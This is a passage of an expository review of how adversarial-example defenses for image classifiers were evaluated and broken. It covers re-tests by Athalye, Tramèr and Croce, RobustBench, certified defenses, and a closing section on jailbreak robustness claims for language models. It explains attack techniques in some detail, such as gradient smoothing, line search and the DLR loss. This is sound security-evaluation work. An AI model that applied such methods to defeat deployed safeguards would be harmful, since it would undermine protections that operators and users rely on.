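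Carlini called his result a partial break and said he had not analyzed the revised defense. Bryniarski, Hingun, Carlini and two colleagues analyzed it the following year in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). Their attack on a version that samples neurons at random used the same idea of steps that don't undo one another. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 5%, every attack produced the chosen wrong label without detection, even with an L∞ budget of 0.01. More than 90% still succeeded when the detector rejected half of all ordinary images.

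Bryniarski and colleagues had converted the model from one software library to another, which could have introduced an error. They sent their images to Shan and colleagues, who confirmed that the images evaded the detector. The experiment and the tests of the countermeasures used different pictures, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. The experiment still shows that random sampling of neurons didn't make the defense robust.

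### Which version must an attack address?

A published defense can exist as the description in the paper, the code its authors release, and the trained model that produced their numbers. A critic normally has only the first two. If the released code matches the description and an attack within the threat model breaks it, the published claim is in doubt, and authors who say their own model was different need to release it. Kannan and colleagues said their own logit pairing models were different but did not release them.

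Each new version of the code that Diallo and Patras released made it less clear which defense the paper had evaluated. The first break refutes the published result if the first release implemented that defense faithfully. Diallo and Patras say the release was incomplete, in which case the break applies to code they no longer stand behind, and readers need another way to identify the version that produced the published result. It was enough for Carlini to attack the code they offered at each stage.

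A critic can also attack the wrong version of a defense. Athalye and colleagues had reported reducing stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons, to 0% accuracy. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) reports that a flaw in their re-implementation weakened the defense, and that their proposed attack was not effective against a correct implementation. The correction undermines the evidence for the break but does not show that the defense is robust. A critic who rebuilds a defense should therefore first reproduce its original results, or ask its authors to check the attack images, as Bryniarski and colleagues did.

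Whether a repair creates a new claim depends on what it changes. Correcting a typing error so that the code does what the paper describes doesn't change the claim, although the authors still have to rerun the experiments. Adding a step that the paper doesn't mention, such as Sabre's rounding, creates a different defense. Fixing a bug in the attack code changes only the measurement. Sabre's first break did this, because the wrapper Carlini removed affected the gradient but not the model's answers. The natural response would have been to publish the lower accuracy, but Diallo and Patras changed the model instead.

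Whoever repairs a defense should be the first to test the repair. If critics had to break every new version before anyone could doubt it, authors could maintain a claim indefinitely by making small changes. Even with years of practice, Carlini needed two and a half hours to break the basic honeypot defense, from first looking at the code to the final attack. But an old break can't be treated as refuting every later version, or nobody could ever improve a defense. Authors should therefore not carry over the old version's robustness figure, and they should attack the repaired defense with full knowledge of the repair. Rerunning the old attack is not enough, since a repair designed to stop that attack will usually stop it.

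## How often have published breaks kept to the stated threat model?

Studies that re-test many defenses at once give better evidence of how often critics exceed a stated threat model than individual disputes do. Individual disputes can't show the rate, because people mostly write about the breaks that caused an argument. Four re-testing studies from 2018 to 2022 each cover between nine and several dozen defenses.

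### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined every ICLR 2018 defense that, in their reading, claimed robustness against a white-box attacker, except for two papers with mathematical proofs of robustness. They also left out a paper on ensemble adversarial training because it claimed only black-box robustness. They concluded that seven of the remaining nine papers relied on masked gradients, and they reported breaking six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly.

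The two claims that held both came from adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy at an L∞ perturbation limit of 0.031. Cascade adversarial training, by Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, uses an iterative attack to make adversarial images on one network and adds them to the training set of a second. The team claimed 16% accuracy at a limit of 0.015, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. The defense is weak, since Mądry's method gives over 70% at the same limit, but the team had tested it with a strong attack and reported the result.

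"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" counts six complete breaks "in the original threat model", which is too many. Three clearly qualify: thermometer encoding, PixelDefend, and Xie and colleagues' random resizing. The attack on Guo and colleagues' input transformations fit the threat model in the first version of their paper but not the second. The count also includes local intrinsic dimensionality, which Ma and colleagues had not proposed as a defense. The attack on stochastic activation pruning didn't work against a correct implementation, according to a later erratum.

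### Thirteen defenses from 2018 to 2020

Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defenses that ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS had accepted, each to illustrate a different idea. If they expected two defenses to fail in the same way, they took only one. They published results for every defense on their initial list. They read all thirteen as claiming white-box robustness and say they tested each under the threat model it claimed. Budgets in this table are L∞ unless stated:

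| Defense | Budget in the attack | Accuracy claimed or reproduced | Accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| The Odds Are Odd | 8/255 | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Generative classifiers | 8/255 | Not given | 1% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | L0, no fixed limit | Over 75% at 55 pixels | Median change of 14.8 pixels |
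| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | 0.031 | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR | 0.031 | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% |
| Temporal dependency (speech) | No limit | Not comparable | Median change rose from 41 to 46 |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |
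| Turning a weakness into a strength | The paper's own, not restated | Not given | 0% |

The critics tested EMPIR, a vote among three networks that store numbers at different precision, with a smaller budget than the original evaluation used. This favored the defense, since any image within 0.031 is also within 0.1. For the Fourier defense, a median of 14.8 pixels means that half the images fail within 15 pixels, so accuracy at 55 pixels can't be much above 50%. The speech defense had no limit on the change, so its result is the increase in the change an attack needed, from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

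The attacks mostly combined known techniques. One target was ensemble diversity, a defense that trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels. Its designers had tested it with ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%, and a different attack eliminated the remaining accuracy.

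k-winners-take-all was harder because its designers had made the gradient useless on purpose. In each layer, the network keeps only the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many neurons on or off and make the scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 small random changes at each step, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope.

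"Turning a weakness into a strength" rejects an image if random noise changes the network's answer too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the label. An adversarial image must therefore be stable under noise but still close to a boundary between labels. The critics made a high-confidence adversarial image $x'$ and searched the line between it and the original:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

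A binary search over α usually found a point that passed both tests. Every point on the line is closer to the original than $x'$ is, so none of them can exceed the budget.

Three defenses kept a substantial share of their accuracy under attack, though not always because of the defense. Mixup inference, which averages the network's answers over blends of the input with other images, ended at 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without it. ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training ended with lower accuracy than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

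The paper's abstract describes all thirteen evaluations as attempts at adaptive attacks, but the paper's accounts of the individual defenses mention no adaptive evaluation for the Fourier defense, the cross-entropy defense or error-correcting codes, and no explicit one for EMPIR. The Fourier team had only checked that their filter repaired adversarial images made against the unfiltered classifier, which tests the defense against an oblivious attacker, one who doesn't know about the filter.

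Tramèr and colleagues contacted every team before publishing and offered them the attack code or images. Twelve teams confirmed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth didn't reply.

### One attack suite for about fifty networks

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) instead ran the same attacks on every defense they tested. Their suite, AutoAttack, contains two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and a random search that uses only the network's scores. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

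The two versions of PGD use different losses. The usual loss, cross-entropy, can fail when a network is very confident, because its gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 has this effect without changing a single label. Croce and Hein's alternative divides one difference between scores by another:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

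Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the ratio. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD left accuracy at 79.7% with cross-entropy and at 41.2% with a targeted form of the new loss.

Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components and found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight, but the median was only 3.9. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, went from 47.0% to 44.0%, which few people would call a break. All nine results for randomized defenses also fell, seven by more than 10 points, although Croce and Hein had to estimate the original figure for six of the nine.

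On one MNIST network, an AutoAttack re-test came within 0.7 percentage points of the true accuracy under attack. The network's paper had reported 96.4%, AutoAttack found 94.0%, and a mathematical proof guarantees at least 93.3%.

Croce and Hein state that they tested the randomized defenses under each paper's own budget. They don't state this for the other defenses, but they list a budget and compare their result with the reported one, which implies that the budgets match. Several teams didn't reply or couldn't supply a model or code, so the sample leaves out defenses that nobody outside the original team could run.

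### Would AutoAttack have been enough?

The conference reviewers of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues asked whether its thirteen custom attacks were necessary. One asked why the paper hadn't used query-based attacks on every defense instead. Another noted that many of the defenses were broken by PGD with better settings, which AutoAttack finds automatically, and asked how many had needed a custom attack.

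The two studies share four defenses. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0% on the cross-entropy defense and to 0% and 1% on two ensemble-diversity models, so those didn't need a custom attack. It left a k-winners network at 18.5%, while the custom attack reduced two other k-winners networks to almost nothing. On ME-Net without adversarial training, AutoAttack left accuracy at 18.2% and the custom attack left it at 15%. With adversarial training, AutoAttack left it at 26.3% and the custom attack at 32%, though the two groups may have tested different models.

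AutoAttack can't run directly on the five detectors among the thirteen defenses, because someone first has to write a loss that covers both the classifier and the detector. Tramèr and colleagues also argue that for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Croce and Hein don't dispute this, since they recommend AutoAttack only as a minimal test. The argument may not apply to AI agents that write a new attack for each defense, like those in the AutoAdvExBench tests.

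### Nine defenses that adapt at test time

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022), AutoAttack's designers and others tested nine defenses that run an optimization on each image, or on the network itself, before classifying the image. The tests used CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for eight defenses and 2/255 for the other. All nine were less accurate under attack than their designers had reported. Five fell short by more than 10 percentage points, and four of those lost over half their reported accuracy. The largest drop was from 65.1% to 12.6%.

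The main claim of such a defense is usually that it improves an existing network, so even a small drop in robust accuracy can refute it. SODEF, which is built on neural differential equations, had a reported robust accuracy of 57.8%. The underlying network scored 53.9% without it, and Croce and colleagues measured 52.2% with it. Three other defenses also made an already robust network slightly worse.

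Part of the overestimate arose because AutoAttack returns the original picture when its attack fails. The SODEF team had run AutoAttack on the underlying network and passed the output to the defended one. The underlying network already resisted most attacks, so most of the pictures passed on were unaltered. When Croce and colleagues instead submitted the most damaging altered version of every picture, SODEF's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

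Croce and colleagues say they respected each defense's threat model "when clearly defined in the corresponding paper or code", and otherwise assumed a white-box attacker. Two cases show how they handled threat models whose limits were disputable.

The anti-adversary defense, by Motasem Alfarra and colleagues, slightly changes each image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already gives. The label almost never changes, so an image that fools the plain classifier fools the defended one too. Alfarra's team had pointed this out, and their 79.2% accuracy came from tests without transfer attacks. Croce and colleagues reduced it to 63.7% with a transfer attack, but Alfarra's team could have objected that they had excluded such attacks. Croce and colleagues therefore also ran an attack that uses only the classifier's labels and needs no other network. With 10,000 queries per image,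 it left accuracy at 66.6%, the same as without the defense.

A defense by Chengzhi Mao and colleagues compares each image with others, but the paper doesn't make clear where those other images come from. In the released code, they come from the attacker's own batch, so Croce and colleagues let the attacker alter the whole batch. They then built a version that kept the comparison images hidden from the attacker. The defense did not improve on the underlying network in either version.

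### Ten defenses compared

The second column describes the attacker covered by the claim, as the critics interpreted it. A question mark means the sources don't settle the entry. "Same" means the attack used the budget in the claim.

| Defense | Attacker in the claim | Budget in the claim | Attacker and budget in the test | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy found | Defenders' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
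| Thermometer encoding, adversarially trained | White-box | L∞ 0.031 | White-box, same | 80% | 30% | None recorded |
| Input transformations | White-box, or unaware of the filter? | Normalized L2, 1% and above | White-box, 1% | Over 60% | 0% | May be stronger if the quilting details are secret |
| Cascade adversarial training | White-box | L∞ 0.015 | White-box, same | 16% | 15% | None recorded |
| k-winners-take-all | White-box | L∞ 8/255 | White-box, same | 50.0% | 0.16% | Confirmed the attack? |
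| Sparse Fourier transform | White-box? | L0, 55 pixels | White-box, median 14.8 pixels | Over 75% | About 50% at most | Confirmed the attack? |
| EMPIR | White-box | L∞ 0.1 | White-box, 0.031 | 13.5% | 1.5% | Confirmed the attack? |
| Mixup inference | White-box | L∞ 8/255 | White-box, same | About 57% | 43.9% | Confirmed the attack |
| Feature scattering | ? | L∞ 8/255 | White-box, same | 60.6% | 36.6% | None recorded |
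| Anti-adversary | ? | L∞ 8/255 | Labels only, same | 79.2% | 66.6% | Had noted the transfer weakness |
| Score-based purification | White-box? | L∞ 8/255 | White-box, same | 69.7% | 33.7% | None recorded |

Three responses have a question mark because Tramèr and colleagues don't name the team that didn't reply. It can't have been the Mixup team, which corresponded with them about which version to test.

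### What the counts can support

The four studies give strong evidence that attacks kept to the stated budgets. No break of an image classifier depended on a larger change than the critics say the defense allowed, and several attacks used smaller changes.

The evidence on attacker knowledge is weaker because the critics decided what each paper had claimed. A reviewer with a background in security complained that Tramèr and colleagues hadn't made clear which attacker each defense assumed, and still thought so after reading their reply that all thirteen were white-box. The reviewer wanted to know whether each attacker could obtain gradients, scores, labels or training data. For example, if the Fourier defense was meant only to repair images made without knowledge of its filter, the attack on it was outside what the defense claimed. To settle such cases, someone other than the critics would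 have to read the defense papers and record their claims.

The twelve confirmations don't show whether the attacks kept to the stated threat models either. A team can confirm that its model mislabels the attack images without agreeing that its paper claimed a defense against such an attacker. Guo and colleagues, for example, still had a reservation about the quilting details.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they tested, but this is not a failure rate for published defenses. They chose defenses that would teach readers something about attacks, and they mostly avoided papers whose main idea was adversarial training. Croce and Hein tested many defenses of that kind, and most lost only a few points. The ICLR 2018 study comes closest to an unbiased sample because its papers were selected by a rule, but it covers only nine papers from a single year.

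The four tallies also can't be added together, because some defenses appear in more than one. Mądry and colleagues' method is in both the 2018 study and the AutoAttack study, and four other defenses are in both 2020 studies. The teams share members too. Carlini was on two of them, and Croce and Hein were on the other two, so if one of these critics tends to read claims broadly, that could affect more than one count.

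## What makes a robustness claim testable?

Critics who re-test defenses have often had to decide for themselves what a paper claimed. Researchers have tried to prevent this by writing rules for stating claims and by running contests and leaderboards that apply the same conditions to everyone. Some defenders avoid much of the argument by proving that their defense works.

### Rules for stating a claim

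In their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim, which is 90% accuracy within an L∞ distance of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. Anyone who brings accuracy below 90% under those conditions has refuted it. The example still omits the dataset and whether the 90% covers all test images or only those the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. Under the second reading, a classifier that is right on 95% of ordinary images would have a robust accuracy of 85.5% over all test images.

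They also recommend listing what the attacker knows instead of relying on labels such as "white-box". The list covers the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, and whether the attacker knows the defense's random choices or only their distribution. If the weights are secret, it should also say whether the attacker can send queries and what those queries return. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) quotes papers that use the labels inconsistently. Shan and colleagues, for example, call an attacker who knows the model but not its training data "white box", while another team calls an attacker with almost the same knowledge "gray-box".

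Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to send queries. A claim can be testable without meeting this minimum. The robustness claim for ensemble adversarial training, for example, assumed an attacker who can't send queries, and critics could still test it with transfer attacks.

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues also ask defenders to state the attacker's goal. The makers of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, so an attack that makes a harmless program look malicious would not refute their claim. Carlini and colleagues also explain what a defender may assume the attacker doesn't know. A defense can keep random numbers secret if it draws new ones for each image and the attacker knows their distribution, but it can't rely on the secrecy of a fixed random vector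 added to every output, because an attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Critics, for their part, must keep to the stated threat model or say openly that they have left it. This requires careful reading, and Athalye and colleagues themselves counted two doubtful cases as breaks within the original threat model.

The guide ends with a long checklist of tests, which Carlini and colleagues describe as "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could satisfy every item, and Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses at the time, does not satisfy all of them. The checklist helps authors find mistakes, but completing it is not evidence of robustness.

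### One claim, rewritten

Suppose a paper states, "Our randomized detector stops 95% of white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 that use imperceptible changes." This claim and the numbers below are invented, but each line covers a point that has caused a real dispute.

| Item | Vague claim | Testable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and budget | "Imperceptible" | L∞ of at most 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, measured on the saved 8-bit image |
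| Result | "Stops 95% of attacks" | For at least 60% of the 10,000 test images, the system labels the original correctly and labels or rejects every permitted version correctly |
| Knowledge | "White-box" | The attacker has the code, weights, thresholds and training data |
| Randomness | Not stated | The attacker knows the distribution, and the system draws afresh for each submission. An altered image counts as a failure if it has more than a 1% chance of being accepted with a wrong label |
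| Queries and outputs | Not stated | Ten submissions per image to the live system, which returns a label or a rejection but no scores. Unlimited runs on a private copy |
| Computation | Not stated | No limit |
| False-positive rate | Not stated | The system rejects at most 1% of unaltered test images |
| Code version | Not stated | Release 1.0, with a published digital fingerprint of the code and weights |

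The result falls from 95% to 60% because the first figure was a share of the attacks that the authors happened to run, while the second is a share of images and has to hold against attacks that nobody has tried. Sensible authors would therefore leave a margin. To refute the 60% claim, a critic needs failures on more than 4,000 images, including any that the system mislabels or rejects even when they are unaltered.

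Measuring the saved file removes the ambiguity between budgets of 8/255 and 0.031. The first allows eight whole steps of 1/255, and the second allows only seven.

The 1% threshold makes a randomized defense testable. A critic can run an altered image 1,000 times on a private copy of the defense, using random draws that played no part in the attack. About ten wrong answers would be consistent with the threshold, and 30 would be strong evidence of a failure. A customer can also use the threshold to calculate the risk from repeated attempts. An image with a 1% chance of getting through per submission has a 9.6% chance of getting through at least once in ten submissions.

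The fingerprint in the last line is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. A fingerprint would have shown which version of Sabre produced the published results.

### Contests and leaderboards

A contest can settle most of these points in advance. Mądry and colleagues' contests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used a fixed perturbation budget, and the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest used human judges. But each of Mądry's contests tests only one network. According to *RobustBench*, the best three attacks on the CIFAR-10 network differed by only 0.03 and 0.04 percentage points. The attacks could have almost reached the network's true robust accuracy, or attackers could have tuned their methods to this one network.

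RobustBench applies one set of rules to many defenses. It assumes a white-box attacker and fixes the perturbation budget at L∞ 8/255 or L2 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and L∞ 4/255 for ImageNet. Defenders must publish a paper and share their trained model with the organizers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has found with another attack.

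RobustBench excludes three kinds of defense:

- classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, such as those that round their inputs
- classifiers that make random choices at test time
- classifiers that run an optimization loop on each image

The organizers argue that no standard test works reliably on these designs, and that the designs often make attacks harder without making the classifier more robust. Re-tests of nine test-time defenses support them, since all nine were weaker than reported.

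One objection to these restrictions is that they favor adversarial training. *RobustBench* concedes a "potential bias in our leaderboard" and promises that the restrictions will be lifted if reliable tests appear. According to the benchmark's website, some of the excluded designs have provable guarantees. The leaderboard therefore ranks only permitted designs and can't show whether an excluded one would do better. Another site, RobustML, accepted any defense and relied on volunteers to test the claims, but they seldom did.

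AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for permitted designs. It measured 18.5% accuracy for one k-winners-take-all network, but the organizers reduced that to 7.4% by restarting AutoAttack's random-search attack 30 times. The tool now warns users when random search lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, because such a drop is a sign of gradient masking.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found 186 models on the four leaderboards for adversarial changes. None of the 98 in the main CIFAR-10 ranking dates from after 2024. Bunzel names a network with 75.28% robust accuracy as the most robust, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network first, probably because Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone. RobustBench also counts outside attacks, such as the one that reduced a 75.28% entry to 73.10%.

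AutoAttack is still the usual test in 2026, but researchers run it in different ways. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses three of its attacks on a quarter of the test images and reports accuracies about half a point above the leaderboard's. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs the full suite on 1,024 images and presents AutoAttack as a response to the 2019 checklist. AutoAttack covers some items on the checklist, such as using different kinds of attack, but the checklist also includes attacks designed for the particular defense, which a fixed suite can't provide.

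### Claims with a proof

Certified defenses come with a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can alter the label of a particular image. The proof covers every attack within that budget, including ones not yet invented, regardless of how the attacker searches, how many steps they take or what they know.

Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analyzed in 2019, is one of the best-known methods. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If that label has a probability $p$ above one half, no L2 change smaller than

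$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. A small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so most of the cloud still gets the same label. With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 97.7%, the guaranteed distance is 0.5, the same as RobustBench's L2 budget. In practice the defender estimates $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

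The guarantee applies only to L2 distance. To cover every L∞ change of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed L2 radius would have to reach 1.74. At the same level of agreement, that would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.87 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which would hide most of the picture.

Another gap, which Carlini and colleagues point out, is that such proofs usually cover a specific set of images and not the next image a user submits. A certified accuracy of 60% on the test set is only a statistical estimate of the certified accuracy on new images. A proof also can't make the chosen budget relevant to a real attacker.

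Proven robustness figures tend to be much lower than those measured with attacks. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers in Tramèr's comparison, the proven figure was 39% and the attack figure was 79%. Part of that gap may come from real robustness that nobody can prove, and part from attacks that nobody has found. If someone fooled a certified classifier within its budget, the proof or the software would have to contain a mistake, except that methods relying on sampling also have a small chance of error.

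### Are the standard threat models realistic?

A robustness claim can be testable even if the attacker it describes doesn't exist. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no evidence of an incident caused by adversarial examples. They then studied about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that a security company's phishing detector had found hard to classify. Most were unlike the detector's training data. They looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found that the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

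This is reasonable evidence that many attackers use simple methods, but the sample could easily have missed sophisticated ones because it contained only pages the detector was uncertain about. The detector would have confidently misclassified a good adversarial page. Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

Some researchers want threat models to include the attacker's costs, and they value defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. But costs are hard to define. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but was the slowest of the top four. The third-placed team used 608 queries and finished soonest. A claim that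 a defense makes attacks "more expensive" is not testable until it specifies whether the expense is in queries, money or working hours.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). They found that the threat models researchers commonly study all apply somewhere in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has information that would rarely be available.

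For many companies, robustness may not be worth its cost in ordinary accuracy. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model of accuracy $A$ with a robust one that is less accurate by $z$. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and none fools the robust one. If all errors cost the same and a share $p$ of inputs are attacks, the robust model is better only when

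$$pA > z$$

Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 networks in the L∞ ranking were on average 7.6 points less accurate on ordinary images than comparable undefended networks. With $A$ at 95%, attacks would have to make up 8% of all inputs to justify that loss. If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.09%. A customer can make this calculation only if a paper reports the loss of ordinary accuracy with the robustness figure.

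### Claims without a fixed budget

More realistic threat models often have no fixed budget, which makes claims harder to test. Rando and colleagues describe this problem for language models, where attackers write prompts to make a model produce harmful text. Image attacks need a limit on how much they change the image, because replacing a cat with a dog should change the label. A language model that should never give bomb-making instructions should refuse to give them whatever the prompt, so researchers usually allow any prompt. Some also let the attacker retrain the model.

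Several parts of a robustness claim are hard to specify for language models. There is no perturbation distance to measure, and people disagree about which outputs are harmful. Getting a model to repeat harmful text that the attacker supplied may not reveal any real weakness. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the outputs, but a defense that uses the same judge as a filter could get a perfect score without being safe. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so critics may not know which version they attacked.

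In the 2026 version of their paper, retitled *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance scientific understanding work on narrower, formally defined problems. One possible limit would let the attacker add only a fixed-length prefix to the prompt. Critics could check whether an attack stayed within that limit as easily as they can with a limit of 8/255, but real attackers would have just as little reason to respect it.
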